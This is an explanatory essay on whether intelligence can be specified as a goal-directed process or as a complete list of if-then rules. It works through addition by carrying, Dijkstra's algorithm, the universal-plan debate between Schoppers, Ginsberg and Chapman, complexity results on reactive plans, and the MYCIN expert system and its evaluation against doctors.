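# Can intelligence be specified as a general goal-directed process rather than a complete list of if-then rules?

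## What is the difference between a list of rules and a goal-directed process?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system turns circumstances into actions, such as a chess position into a move or an address into a series of turns. Its designers can write down what to do in each set of circumstances, or they can state a goal, such as winning the game or reaching the address, and give the system a general method for working out how to achieve it. Researchers have built systems of both kinds and many that combine the two. They disagree about whether the difference matters to intelligence or only the resulting behaviour does.

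A situation is everything about the present circumstances that is relevant to what to do next. A policy is any mapping from situations to actions, however it is stored or computed. A per-case rule is an instruction of the form "if the situation is of this kind, do that", written by a person or learned by a machine for that kind of situation. The extreme form of a list of per-case rules is a lookup table, which has one row for every situation, listing the action to take. Two small problems, adding numbers and finding a way through a town, illustrate the remaining terms.

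### Addition

Suppose a machine has to add two three-digit numbers, with leading zeros allowed. Each number has 1,000 possible values, so a complete table of sums has a million rows. For two $n$-digit numbers, the table has $10^n \times 10^n = 10^{2n}$ rows, and each extra digit multiplies that by a hundred. At ten digits, the table has $10^{20}$ rows.

Carrying, the method children learn at school, needs far less. It uses a table with 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 rows, one for each combination of a digit from the first number, a digit from the second and a carry of 0 or 1. Each row gives a digit to write and a new carry. The machine uses the table in a loop. It starts at the right with a carry of 0, finds the matching row, writes the digit and takes the new carry one column to the left. When the columns run out, it writes down any carry left over. For 478 + 356, it looks up 8, 6, 0 (write 4, carry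 1), then 7, 5, 1 (write 3, carry 1), then 4, 3, 1 (write 8, carry 0), and the answer is 834. The same 200 rows work for numbers of any length.

We can prove that carrying works for all long sums without checking them one by one. Suppose that after $k$ columns the digits written so far form the number $W$, the carry is $c$, and $W + c \cdot 10^k$ equals the sum of the two numbers formed by the last $k$ digits. The row for the next column takes its digits $a$ and $b$ and the carry $c$, and gives a digit $s$ and a new carry $c'$ with $a + b + c = s + 10c'$. So the equation still holds after $k+1$ columns. Since it holds trivially at the start, it also holds at the end. Carrying is a clear example of a general procedure, which is a fixed, compact method that gives correct results in many cases, including ones nobody listed.

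In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) illustrates this contrast with a thought experiment. A person who cannot add sits alone in a room with a book, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and has to hand back the totals. Book A is a table with an entry for every possible list. That makes $10^{200}$ entries, while Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$ (a more usual estimate is $10^{80}$). Keeping only $10^{20}$ of the entries doesn't help, since the chance that a random list is among them is one in $10^{180}$. Book B is the size of a pamphlet and holds a 10-by-10 table of digit sums and four short procedures, which use the same table to handle carries. Levesque argues that someone who memorised Book B could really add, even if they had never heard of addition.

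*Artificial Addition* (2007), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the same contrast to make fun of AI research. It describes a world in which people add by instinct and have no idea how they do it. Their calculators look up sums in tables that experts fill in by hand for numbers from zero to one hundred, so "two hundred plus two hundred" produces an error message. People propose storing more facts, letting the machine learn from sets of apples, letting it read the Web, waiting for computers as powerful as brains, or training a neural network (a program that gets its behaviour from numbers adjusted during training) without understanding how it works. Yudkowsky argues that all of these proposals try to get around a missing insight, because nobody in the story is trying to find out what addition is. A device that only repeats sums worked out elsewhere cannot produce a new one.

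*The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of internet text, took more or less the route that Yudkowsky's parable mocks, and that the route works. A list of facts that obey a rule isn't the rule, but induction can lead from the facts to the rule. The essay argues that the analogy between arithmetic and intelligence fails because language and induction are no part of arithmetic but may well be parts of intelligence. Learning from text is therefore an odd way to get to arithmetic but a fairly natural way to get to intelligence.

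Even arithmetic can be learned from data, the approach the parable mocks. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. By April 2026, the smallest entry that had learned from data had 62 adjustable numbers and got all 10,000 random test pairs right. Sixty-two numbers can't store the answers to $10^{20}$ separate sums, so the network must be doing something more like carrying. The test doesn't prove that the network adds every pair correctly, and the entrants, unlike the people in the parable, knew how addition works when they chose their designs and training schedules.

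In the replies to *The world where LLMs are possible*, some readers defended Yudkowsky by arguing that a network that has learned arithmetic doesn't explain arithmetic and is just another inexplicable thing that can do it. That seems right as a point about what the builders understand. But whether a method is general doesn't depend on whether someone deliberately wrote it down, since a machine can learn a general procedure from examples and a person can write a million per-case rules by hand.

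Carrying is general, but it is not goal-directed. The method never compares two possible digits and keeps the better one. A goal-directed way to add 356 and 478 would be to state the goal (a number that leaves 356 when 478 is subtracted), try 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first number that meets it. This also gives 834, on the 835th try. It is an inefficient way to add, but it shows that generality and goal-directedness are separate properties, which are easy to confuse.

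### Finding a route

In a town with 1,000 junctions, a driver who relies on per-case rules needs a next turn for each combination of current junction and different destination, or 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 entries. A map has to record only the stretches of road between junctions. If three roads meet at the average junction, there are 1,500 stretches, since each has two ends.

A map alone isn't enough to choose a route, so the driver also needs a method for using it. The classic one is Dijkstra's algorithm. It gives the starting point a travel time of zero, then repeatedly picks the unprocessed junction with the shortest known time and checks every road out of it. Whenever a road reaches the next junction faster than any route found so far, the algorithm records the new time and that road. When it picks the destination, the destination's time is final, and tracing the recorded roads back to the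 start gives the route.

Suppose a driver wants to get from A to D on a map with four junctions. The road from A to B takes 4 minutes, A to C takes 2, C to B takes 1, B to D takes 5, and C to D takes 8. The algorithm starts at A and records a time of 4 minutes to B and 2 to C. It checks C next because C is nearest, and finds that going through C cuts the time to B to 3 minutes and reaches D in 10. B is now the nearest remaining junction, and going through it cuts the time to D to 8 minutes. The fastest route is A, C, B, D.

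This is a goal-directed process, a general procedure that chooses actions by their expected effect on a stated goal. The map is the world model, the stored information a system uses to predict the results of its actions. In an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), the computer scientist Richard Sutton describes a model similarly, as something that takes a state and a way of behaving and gives the resulting state. The algorithm also searches, because it generates possible sequences of actions and tests them against the goal before the car moves. This is also optimisation, which is any process that looks for the option scoring highest on a stated measure (here, fewest minutes). Optimisation is the broadest of these terms. Training a neural network is optimisation too, though the trained network may not search at all.

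As long as the town stays the same, the complete table and the map with its search define the same policy, giving the same turn at every junction for every destination. A passenger couldn't tell which one the driver was using, except perhaps by the delay. If the road between C and B closes, only one line has to be deleted from the map, and the search then finds the 9-minute route A, B, D. In the four-junction table, 7 of the 12 entries are now wrong. The entry for "at A, going to D" still reads "turn towards C", and the next entry, at C, sends the driver to the closed road.

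Someone could correct the table, but the natural way to work out the corrections is to search the map. Preparing the larger town's table in advance for every closure of one road would take 1,500 times 999,000 entries, about 1.5 billion, not counting days when two roads close. A change of goal is a bigger problem for the table than a closure. If the driver wants to save fuel instead of time, all 999,000 entries need rechecking, while the search needs new numbers for only 1,500 roads. The search still depends on an accurate map. If nobody deletes the closed road, the algorithm leads the driver to the barrier, just as the table does.

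The main advantage of a table is speed. As *Approximate Distance Oracles with Improved Preprocessing Time* (2011) explains, looking up a distance in a table of all pairs takes constant time, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm may in the worst case have to explore the whole network for a single query. But a full table needs a lot of memory. The survey *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) uses the road network of Western Europe as its main test case, with 18.0 million junctions and 42.5 million one-way connections. A full table for this network has about $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ entries, or about 7.5 million for each connection. The survey compares methods on preparation time, memory and time per query together. Many of these methods compute some things in advance and search for the rest, so practical systems tend to fall between a full table and a pure search.

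### What the rules are about

Dijkstra's algorithm is itself a list of rules. "If this time is shorter than the recorded one, replace it" is as much an if-then instruction as "at A, going to D, turn towards C". Every program consists of such instructions, so following rules doesn't distinguish the algorithm from the table. The difference is in what the rules refer to. The table's rules name particular junctions, while the algorithm's rules refer to times and roads in general, and the map supplies everything particular to the town.

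Alan Turing discussed a related problem in the paper that introduced his test for machine intelligence (Turing, 1950). He was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in all circumstances. He accepted the premise and thought it impossible to write rules for every eventuality, even for traffic lights. A person may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. Stopping is perhaps safest, but that decision may cause another difficulty later.

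Turing denied that anything follows about machines, because the argument confuses two sorts of rule. "Rules of conduct" are precepts such as "stop if you see red lights", which a person can act on and be conscious of. "Laws of behaviour" are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person could lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey complete laws of behaviour, as any machine does. Failing to find such laws would not prove much either. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to an untried number. A table of its behaviour would have around $10^{16}$ rows, all determined by that small program.

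Turing's rules of conduct are close to per-case rules, and a machine's program corresponds to its laws of behaviour. The question of whether a list of if-then rules could specify intelligence must be about rules of conduct, because if it were about laws of behaviour, the answer would be yes for anything that runs on a computer.

### Three claims to keep apart

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave the definition of intelligence that best fits the goal-directed picture: "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" (*What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2007). Sutton repeats the phrase almost word for word in his AIhub interview, and adds that the modern way to state a goal is as a reward, a number that the system tries to maximize. He says such a system isn't told what to do and has to figure it out.

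McCarthy's definition leaves open which processes count as intelligent. "Ability to achieve goals" describes results, and a sufficiently large table would have that ability. "Computational part" refers to the internal process, but McCarthy admits that nobody can yet say in general which kinds of computational procedure should be called intelligent. He wasn't satisfied with just any search, either. In his view, chess programs substituted large amounts of computation for understanding, which showed that their designers had missed some of the mechanisms people use.

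Arguments about lists and goals tend to run together three claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

If the number of situations is finite, a list of rules could in principle produce the same behaviour as a goal-directed process. One could run the process on every situation and write down the answers. Levesque recounts the philosopher Ned Block's argument that this applies to conversation. If a conversational test of intelligence has a maximum length, the number of possible conversations is finite, so a large enough table would pass.

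The feasibility claim is that somebody could actually write the list and store it. Whether this is true depends on the list's size. A phone can easily hold 999,000 turns, but no device will ever hold Book A. A list that is easy to store can also take a long time to write. Any computer can hold a million three-digit sums, but a clerk who entered one every ten seconds would need about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

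The process claim is that intelligence lies in how a system arrives at its behaviour, not in the behaviour itself. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that the person with Book A isn't adding, though every total is correct. He was responding to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man producing perfect Chinese by following a book without understanding a word. Levesque replies that "possible in principle" means nothing when the book cannot exist, and that someone who memorised a book small enough to exist might well acquire the skill. In *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014), Levesque rejects the idea that intelligence is just a bag of tricks, and holds that the science of AI should be concerned with what a behaviour depends on and how a system can achieve it. On Levesque's reading, Turing thought words like "understanding" were too vague to be worth arguing over, and would have settled for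 the right behaviour in an unrestricted conversation.

Size alone cannot decide between them. The 12-entry table for the four-junction town exists, fits on a playing card and gives the right turn every time until a road closes. Anyone who denies that the table finds routes, even when all the roads are open, is relying only on the process claim.

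## How many rules would a complete list need?

Robotics researchers argued over this question from 1987 to the mid-1990s, because some of them wanted to build something close to a complete list. If a robot stops to search for a plan, the world may change before it finishes. Leslie Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, argued that a robot in an unpredictable environment must respond to changes as they happen, and cannot simply follow a plan without checking whether each action worked. One remedy is to work out the responses beforehand, so that the robot only has to recognise its situation and react.

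### Schoppers's universal plans

Marcel Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a way to generate a complete list of rules automatically. A classical planner takes a starting situation and a goal, and produces a sequence of actions. Schoppers's planner takes only the goal. Without information about where the robot will start or what will happen to it, the planner can't plan a single sequence, so it computes in advance a policy that gives an immediately executable action for every possible situation. Schoppers called this policy a universal plan.

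In the version of his test problem in his patent, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method* (1995), a robot arm has to build a tower of toy blocks, with A on B and B on C, while a baby flattens towers, snatches blocks from the robot's hand and throws them at it. A fixed sequence of actions fails the first time the baby interferes.

The planner works backwards from the goal. To get A onto B, the robot must lower its arm, and the description of that action lists three requirements: nothing is on B, the robot is holding A, and the arm is over B. The planner treats each requirement as an intermediate goal, looks for an action that achieves it, and repeats this until it has a tree of goals and actions. It also works out the order for conflicting goals. For example, B has to go onto C before A goes onto B because the gripper can lift only one block at a time.

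At run time, the robot reads its sensors, follows the tree down from the goal until it reaches conditions that already hold, and takes the action it finds there. If the baby grabs A while the arm is over B, "holding A" becomes false, and on the next pass the robot goes to pick A up without needing a new plan.

So a goal-directed process writes this list, and no person has to think of the situations one by one. The process and the list are even harder to separate in Schoppers's doctoral thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989). He notes that the robot could usually find something to do before any planning, by searching the descriptions of its actions, though its choice might come too late or be badly wrong. He regarded the rules that the planner adds as advice to the program that runs the robot.

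### Ginsberg's counting argument

Matthew Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that a universal plan would not fit in any practical memory. His definition excludes entries like "think about your situation and decide what to do". Otherwise, a table could repeat that instruction in every row, and every planner would count as a universal plan.

Suppose a robot has $n$ yes-or-no sensors and $a$ actions that it can switch on or off. Ginsberg assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur, and that the readings contain enough information to determine what to do. There are then $2^n$ situations and $2^a$ possible responses to each, so the number of policies is

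$$(2^a)^{2^n}.$$

With two sensors and one action, there are 16. With five sensors there are over four billion, and a sixth sensor squares that number.

Ginsberg then counts how many policies a small device could hold. A literal table would make his case too easily, so he considers circuits of logic gates, which can exploit regularities that a table would spell out row by row. Each gate has two inputs and one output, and there are 16 types of gate. A circuit of $g$ gates has $2g$ gate inputs and $a$ connections to the actions, and each of these can come from any of the $g$ gates or $n$ sensors. The number of circuits is therefore at most

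$$16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}.$$

Each circuit carries out one policy, so there have to be at least as many circuits as policies if every policy is to have one. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

$$4g + (2g+a)\log_2(g+n) \;\geq\; a \cdot 2^n.$$

The right-hand side doubles with every extra sensor, while the left-hand side grows only a little faster than $g$.

When $a = 1$, the circuit only has to decide whether to act. With 20 sensors it needs about 31,000 gates, and with 40 it needs about 15 billion. With 100 sensors, one for each pixel in a 10-by-10 black-and-white image, it would need about $7 \times 10^{27}$. Ginsberg puts the number of gates "on the order of $2^n$", which is loose. The logarithm in the formula is not much smaller than $n$, so the formula gives roughly $2^n/(2n)$. For 20 sensors, this means a few tens of thousands of gates rather than a million. The growth is still exponential,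 so his conclusion holds.

These figures are what a typical policy needs, and exceptions are extremely rare. With 20 sensors and one action, circuits of 30,000 gates, about 3% below the threshold, can implement fewer than one policy in $2^{36{,}000}$. Letting the robot be slightly inaccurate, say by moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, doesn't help either. Ginsberg points out that even if all the actions count as one, the circuit still has to decide when to act, which is the case $a = 1$.

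### Does a robot need a typical policy?

A useful policy may be one of the rare exceptions. Ginsberg accepted this possibility, but thought that anyone who relied on it had to defend it. He also noted that the size of a plan depends on what the sensors report. In the extreme case, if a sensor reported "take action 1 now", the plan would need no gates because the sensor would already have computed which action to take.

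His example was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". The blocks can form $9! = 362{,}880$ different single towers, or about 4.6 million arrangements if they can be divided into several towers, and sensors that detect only whether a block has anything on top of it don't help much. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had found a universal plan for this task, but he had assumed sensors that could detect how much of the word was finished and which block to move first to uncover another. A phone today could store 4.6 million rows, but twenty blocks would have more than $10^{18}$ arrangements.

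Similar chess positions can call for very different moves, which also makes a policy for chess hard to compress. A human player who sees a way to win the opponent's queen can ignore replies that simply give the queen away, but a universal plan has to cover them all.

Ginsberg argued that even the baby was harder to deal with than Schoppers had assumed. If the baby keeps moving the first block while you fetch the second, you might carry both blocks at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom. Your choice depends on where the baby is, whose baby it is, and many other facts that have nothing to do with blocks. In Schoppers's patent, the robot may not touch the baby and cannot put anything out of its reach. The universal plan is small partly because these restrictions exclude most of Ginsberg's solutions, so the plan doesn't have to cover most of the facts he raised.

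David Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that the counting argument shows only that an arbitrary function of $n$ inputs needs an exponentially large circuit, whether or not the function is a plan. The same reasoning would rule out vision, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because most combinations of pixels never occur and the rest fall into kinds that take fairly little computation to recognise. Chapman expected the relation between what an agent perceives and what it should do to have similar structure.

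Ginsberg had anticipated part of this objection. A computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so his argument might seem to show that planning is impossible too. He answered that people figure out what to do, that programs might be able to imitate them, and that this depends on the world being predictable. Chapman replied that a world regular enough for a planner to cope with may also be regular enough for a compact policy. He was right, and the count gives no reason to prefer a planner to a list, because a planner of modest size also produces only one of the $(2^a)^{2^n}$ policies for any given goal.

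Chapman also wrote a program, Blockhead, that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem by copying any stack of blocks it is shown. (Philosophers use the same name for Ned Block's giant table of conversations, which is almost the opposite kind of machine.) Chapman ran it with 45 blocks, which have $45!$ or about $10^{56}$ arrangements, and reported that the program, whose central circuit has 152 gates, acts correctly in all of them.

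The circuit is connected to a visual system with a handful of markers, which are movable pointers to places in the image. The circuit can move a marker onto another one, shift it by a set distance, jump it to the next object in some direction, or place it on something with a given property, such as a block labelled "e". It receives information only about the marked places. To copy a stack, Blockhead marks the bottom block and finds a spare block with the same letter. It runs another marker to the top of any blocks standing on the spare one and moves them to the table one at a time. It then puts the spare block in place and goes on to the next letter. The identity of the blocks it cleared away doesn't matter, so almost all of the $10^{56}$ distinctions are irrelevant.

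The markers also serve as a small memory. Blockhead can act differently in identical scenes, depending on where it left its markers, whereas Ginsberg's universal plan must choose an action from the current sensor readings alone. Chapman cites John Tsotsos's work on vision, where adding a little memory of this kind reduces an exponentially large circuit to one whose size is proportional to the number of pixels.

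The count of 152 gates somewhat understates the program's size because it excludes the visual system, which finds the blocks. That system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulator instead of processing real images. Chapman's markers would be useful for many other tasks, and none of them identifies which block to move next, though a critic could still say that "find a block labelled e" is another convenient sensor like Nilsson's. Chapman showed that a very large number of arrangements doesn't by itself require a large program.

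Blockhead, however, is a general procedure, not a short list of cases. Its circuit refers to "the marked block", much as the rule for carrying in arithmetic refers to "this column", and never to a particular arrangement of blocks. It has no world model and does no search. Chapman wrote it for one task, and it cannot work out how to do another.

### Trading memory for time

Schoppers (1989) defended his plans on different grounds. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* describes a universal plan as a cache, a store of answers that saves a system from working them out again. It uses more memory but takes less time, on average, to choose an action. He thought Ginsberg was arguing from one extreme, in which the robot computes everything when it needs it, against the other, in which it stores everything. Schoppers disliked both but was willing to use more memory. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman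 and Schoppers* (1989) starts by distinguishing plans that give an action for every situation from plans that store actions for only some, mainly to save the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg believed all three of them accepted this distinction.

Schoppers returned to the question of size five years later. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, rejects the assumption that sensors are independent. A block can't be on the table and on another block at the same time, for example, so many combinations of readings never occur. If $w$ situations can occur, he calculates that the average plan grows in proportion to $w/\log w$. (With $n$ independent sensors, $w$ is $2^n$ and we are back to Ginsberg's formula, apart from a constant.)

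The blocks world still has roughly $N^N$ situations for $N$ blocks, but Schoppers found that his plans grew only in proportion to $N^3$. For ten blocks, $N^N$ is ten billion and $N^3$ is a thousand. The plans were smaller because their rules used variables. A rule such as "if something is on the block you need, move it off" applies to every pair of blocks, and the robot works out which block "something" is when it acts.

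Schoppers also gives a general formula for the saving. Suppose each action has $p$ preconditions, $v$ of which introduce an object that the plan hasn't yet identified, and there are $b$ candidates for each such object. The expected size of a plan with variables is then of the order of

$$\left(\frac{w}{\log w}\right)^{1/\log_p (p+(b-1)v)}.$$

Comparing two trees helps explain the exponent. If an action has $p$ preconditions and $v$ unidentified objects, each with $b$ candidates, it has $p + (b-1)v$ branches below it in a plan that lists every candidate separately, but only $p$ in a plan with variables. With three preconditions, one unidentified object and ten candidates, the action has 12 branches in the first plan and 3 in the second. Eight levels down, the plan without variables has $12^8$ branches, or about 430 million, and the plan with variables has $3^8 = 6{,}561$.

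The plan with variables is smaller partly because the robot works out some of the details when it acts. The plan's rules refer to roles, like "the block on top", instead of particular blocks, which makes it less like a table and more like a general procedure.

### A limit on small, fast plans

Until then, the dispute had rested on averages and examples. Complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, made a more precise answer possible. In this field, a plan is small if the memory it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^3$, and its execution is fast if the time it needs stays within the same kind of limit. A quantity that doubles whenever $n$ increases by one eventually exceeds any such limit.

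In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström (1996) describe a situation as a set of facts, each true or false, which actions can change. They require a universal plan to name only actions that the robot can carry out, and to report success exactly when the goal holds. In their weakest sense, such a plan is complete if following it always leads to the goal in a finite number of steps, however many, whenever the goal is reachable.

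Their proof turns a logic problem, 3SAT, into a planning problem. A 3SAT formula has $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause gives three conditions, at least one of which must hold. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. Checking a proposed choice is easy, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a satisfying choice for every formula that has one.

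The planning version has a box to tick for every possible clause. Each of a clause's three conditions can be any of the $n$ variables or its negation, so there are $(2n)^3 = 8n^3$ boxes. The boxes for clauses that aren't in the formula start out ticked. The robot can make an unset variable true or false, and can tick a clause's box once some variable has a value that satisfies the clause. The goal is to tick every box, which is possible exactly when the formula has a solution. No action can undo another, so the robot can take at most $8n^3 + 2n$ steps.

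In a formula with the two clauses "x or y or not z" and "not x or not y or z", the robot can tick both boxes if it makes x true and y false. If it makes x and y true and z false, it can tick the first box but is stuck and can never tick the second. A complete universal plan must avoid every such dead end for every formula with a solution.

Only the starting situation encodes the formula, so all formulas with $n$ variables share the same goal and actions, and one universal plan has to handle them all. If that plan were both small and fast, we could solve any formula by following the plan from the right starting situation and seeing whether it succeeded. This would give us a fast method for 3SAT that needed only a modest amount of stored information for each value of $n$. Every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, would then have such a method, because all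 of them can be converted into 3SAT.

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already proved that this would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. The hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly complicated kinds of questions. A question at the level of 3SAT asks whether there is a choice that works. A question at the next level asks whether there is a choice that works against every possible reply, and each further level adds another choice or reply. Most researchers believe that some questions at each level are harder than any at the level below. This collapse would mean that no question above the second level is harder than the hardest ones at the second. Jonsson and Bäckström's theorem depends on the standard but unproven assumption that the hierarchy doesn't collapse.

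Under that condition, the result is very strong. Karp and Lipton's proof allows the stored help to be anything, even something no computer could calculate, so it doesn't matter how long designers spend preparing the plan or how cleverly they compress it. Jonsson and Bäckström point out that Schoppers's variables can't get around the theorem either. Ginsberg's argument was about arbitrary policies, but this one applies to policies for a single, very simple type of planning problem, in which no action needs more than two conditions.

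Jonsson and Bäckström built on a theorem from Bart Selman's *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* (1994). Under a similar assumption, Selman proved that there is a blocks-world goal that no small, fast universal plan always reaches in the fewest moves. Gupta and Nau had already shown in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (1991) that finding the shortest blocks-world plan is NP-hard (at least as hard as 3SAT), even when the goal specifies where every block must go. These results don't affect Blockhead, which isn't designed to minimize moves. But in some cases of Jonsson and Bäckström's problems, a small, fast plan can't reach the goal at all.

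### Giving up one of the limits

A complete plan is easy to describe if there is no limit on its size. It can be a table that lists, for every situation, the first action of a shortest solution. With 100 facts, the robot can find the right entry by answering 100 yes-or-no questions, one for each fact, but the table has $2^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{30}$.

If the robot has unlimited time, it can use a planner instead of a list of rules. At every step, it finds a shortest plan and carries out the first action. The planner stays the same size for every problem and needs only a moderate amount of working memory, but the time it takes may grow exponentially.

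The plans need to be the shortest ones. Suppose the goal is to press a button, and there is also an unrelated light switch. A planner that doesn't look for the shortest plan might propose "turn the light off, then press the button" when the light is on, and "turn the light on, then press the button" when it is off. Both plans would work, but a robot that carries out only the first action before planning again will flick the switch forever. Jonsson and Bäckström use an equivalent example to show why a planner that always finds a correct plan can still be an incomplete policy.

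This comparison leaves out a practical advantage of the planner, which does work only for the situations that come up, while a table has to include every possible situation. A robot that makes one decision a second for thirty years makes fewer than a billion decisions. With 100 facts, it would use at most about one in $10^{21}$ of the table's entries. But a single decision may take the planner longer than the robot can wait. A goal-directed process doesn't make hard problems easy, and the theorem gives no reason to think it would.

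### Where short lists are still possible

The theorem rules out a small, fast and complete policy for planning problems in general, but some kinds of problem do have one. If a planner can find shortest plans quickly, as Dijkstra's algorithm can in route-finding, running it at every step gives a policy that is both small and fast. Jonsson and Bäckström left open whether such policies always exist when some plan can be found quickly but the shortest one can't.

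In the blocks world, at least, a short policy does exist. A block is out of place if its position, or that of any block beneath it, differs from the goal. If an out-of-place block is on another block and has nothing on top of it, the robot moves it to the table. When no such blocks remain, the robot moves blocks from the table to their final positions, building each tower from the bottom up. This policy never moves a block more than twice, needs no memory, and works for any number of blocks.

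*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) shows that many other standard planning domains have simple policies that work for any number of objects. It also suggests that others probably don't, such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, where some wrong pushes can't be undone. Neural networks of fixed size, including transformers, probably can't solve such problems in general. The number of rules a complete policy needs therefore depends heavily on the domain, and neither Ginsberg's pessimism nor Chapman's optimism holds everywhere.

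Randomness can help in some domains. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) let plans make random choices and judged their completeness in terms of probability. They found small, fast plans for a restricted class of problems that is, in the worst case, as hard as planning in general. Such plans can exist for problems this hard presumably because the time limit applies to choosing each action, not to the number of actions. When they compared their program with an ordinary planner, neither was consistently faster.

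A designer can also accept a plan that is sometimes wrong. Chapman and Philip Agre had built a program called Pengi, which chose its moves in a video game without planning ahead. Ginsberg classed it as an approximate universal plan, though Chapman rejected that label. Ginsberg thought the approach was reasonable for video games and for skills like walking, where quick reactions matter most, but extra thinking time doesn't improve its results. He suggested defining cognitive behaviour as behaviour that improves with more mental effort. A lookup table doesn't meet this definition even if every entry is correct, so the definition is a version of the claim that intelligence is a process rather than a list of rules. Chapman admitted that Pengi worked in only one domain, didn't improve with practice, and couldn't cope with some new situations.

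Nilsson proposed a compromise in which the table's action for some situations is "plan". Ginsberg agreed that this solves the problem, but thought it reduces the table to a store of plans the robot already has. He doubted that looking up those plans took most of the computation. Schoppers had shown that organising the table as a decision tree cut lookup time by about 30%, but deciding what to do when no stored plan applied probably took the most computation.

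Ginsberg concluded that a robot prepared only for reasonably likely situations, or even for all "vaguely likely" ones, must either be able to plan again when something else happens or remain limited by what its designers foresaw. He did not claim that preparing for all those situations was impractical. None of the theorems gives the number of rules that the likely situations require in a field such as medicine. That number depends on how much of the work consists of rare cases, and the builders of expert systems had to find this out by writing the rules.

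## How far did hand-written rules get?

Expert systems are programs that do part of a specialist's job by applying rules collected from specialists. Companies and laboratories built thousands of them, mostly in the 1980s. They are the best evidence of what hand-written rules can achieve, because their builders tried them on real medical records and customer orders.

An expert system keeps its rules separate from its interpreter, the program that decides which rule to apply next. The interpreter contains no medical or engineering knowledge, so it can run many different sets of rules. It can also use one rule's conclusion as another's condition. Each rule mentions only a few features of a situation, unlike a row in a lookup table, which describes the situation completely.

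### MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to identify organisms that might be causing a serious infection and to recommend drugs, often before lab results were available. It had about 500 rules. One of the best known is that if the infection is primary bacteremia (bacteria in the blood with no known source elsewhere in the body), the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

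The interpreter starts with a question, such as which organism is present, and collects every rule that could help answer it. The rule above applies only if the infection is primary bacteremia. If that hasn't been established, it becomes a new question, and the interpreter looks for rules that determine the type of infection. Those rules have conditions too, so the process repeats until it reaches facts that no rule can supply, such as where the sample came from, and MYCIN prompts the doctor for them. This method, called backward chaining, resembles the way Schoppers's planner worked back from a finished tower to the robot's next move.

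The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. If a second rule supports *Bacteroides* with a factor of 0.4, MYCIN closes 40% of the remaining gap between 0.7 and 1:

$$0.7 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.82.$$

A few hundred rules can cover far more than a few hundred situations. Suppose 20 yes-or-no findings each count as evidence for a disease, and each has its own rule. Together, the 20 rules cover all $2^{20}$ combinations of findings, just over a million, while a table would need a row for each combination. Twenty rules are enough only if the findings count separately. If two findings together mean something that neither means alone, somebody has to write another rule for the pair.

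*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten past cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose difficult cases, with at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN and eight people prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The eight were five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a junior doctor) and a medical student, and they could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment the patient had actually received counted as a tenth prescription for each case.

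Eight outside specialists then judged all the prescriptions, which came in random order and a standard format. They didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if it matched the judge's own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
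|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The judges accepted only 55.5% of the faculty specialists' prescriptions on average. Experts in this field often disagree, so MYCIN's 65% acceptance rate doesn't mean it was wrong 35% of the time. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone and many judges wanted two drugs. The judges split evenly on one of those cases. Like MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors never missed a treatable organism, but this was partly because they prescribed more drugs. In six cases they gave two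 or three where one or none would have been enough.

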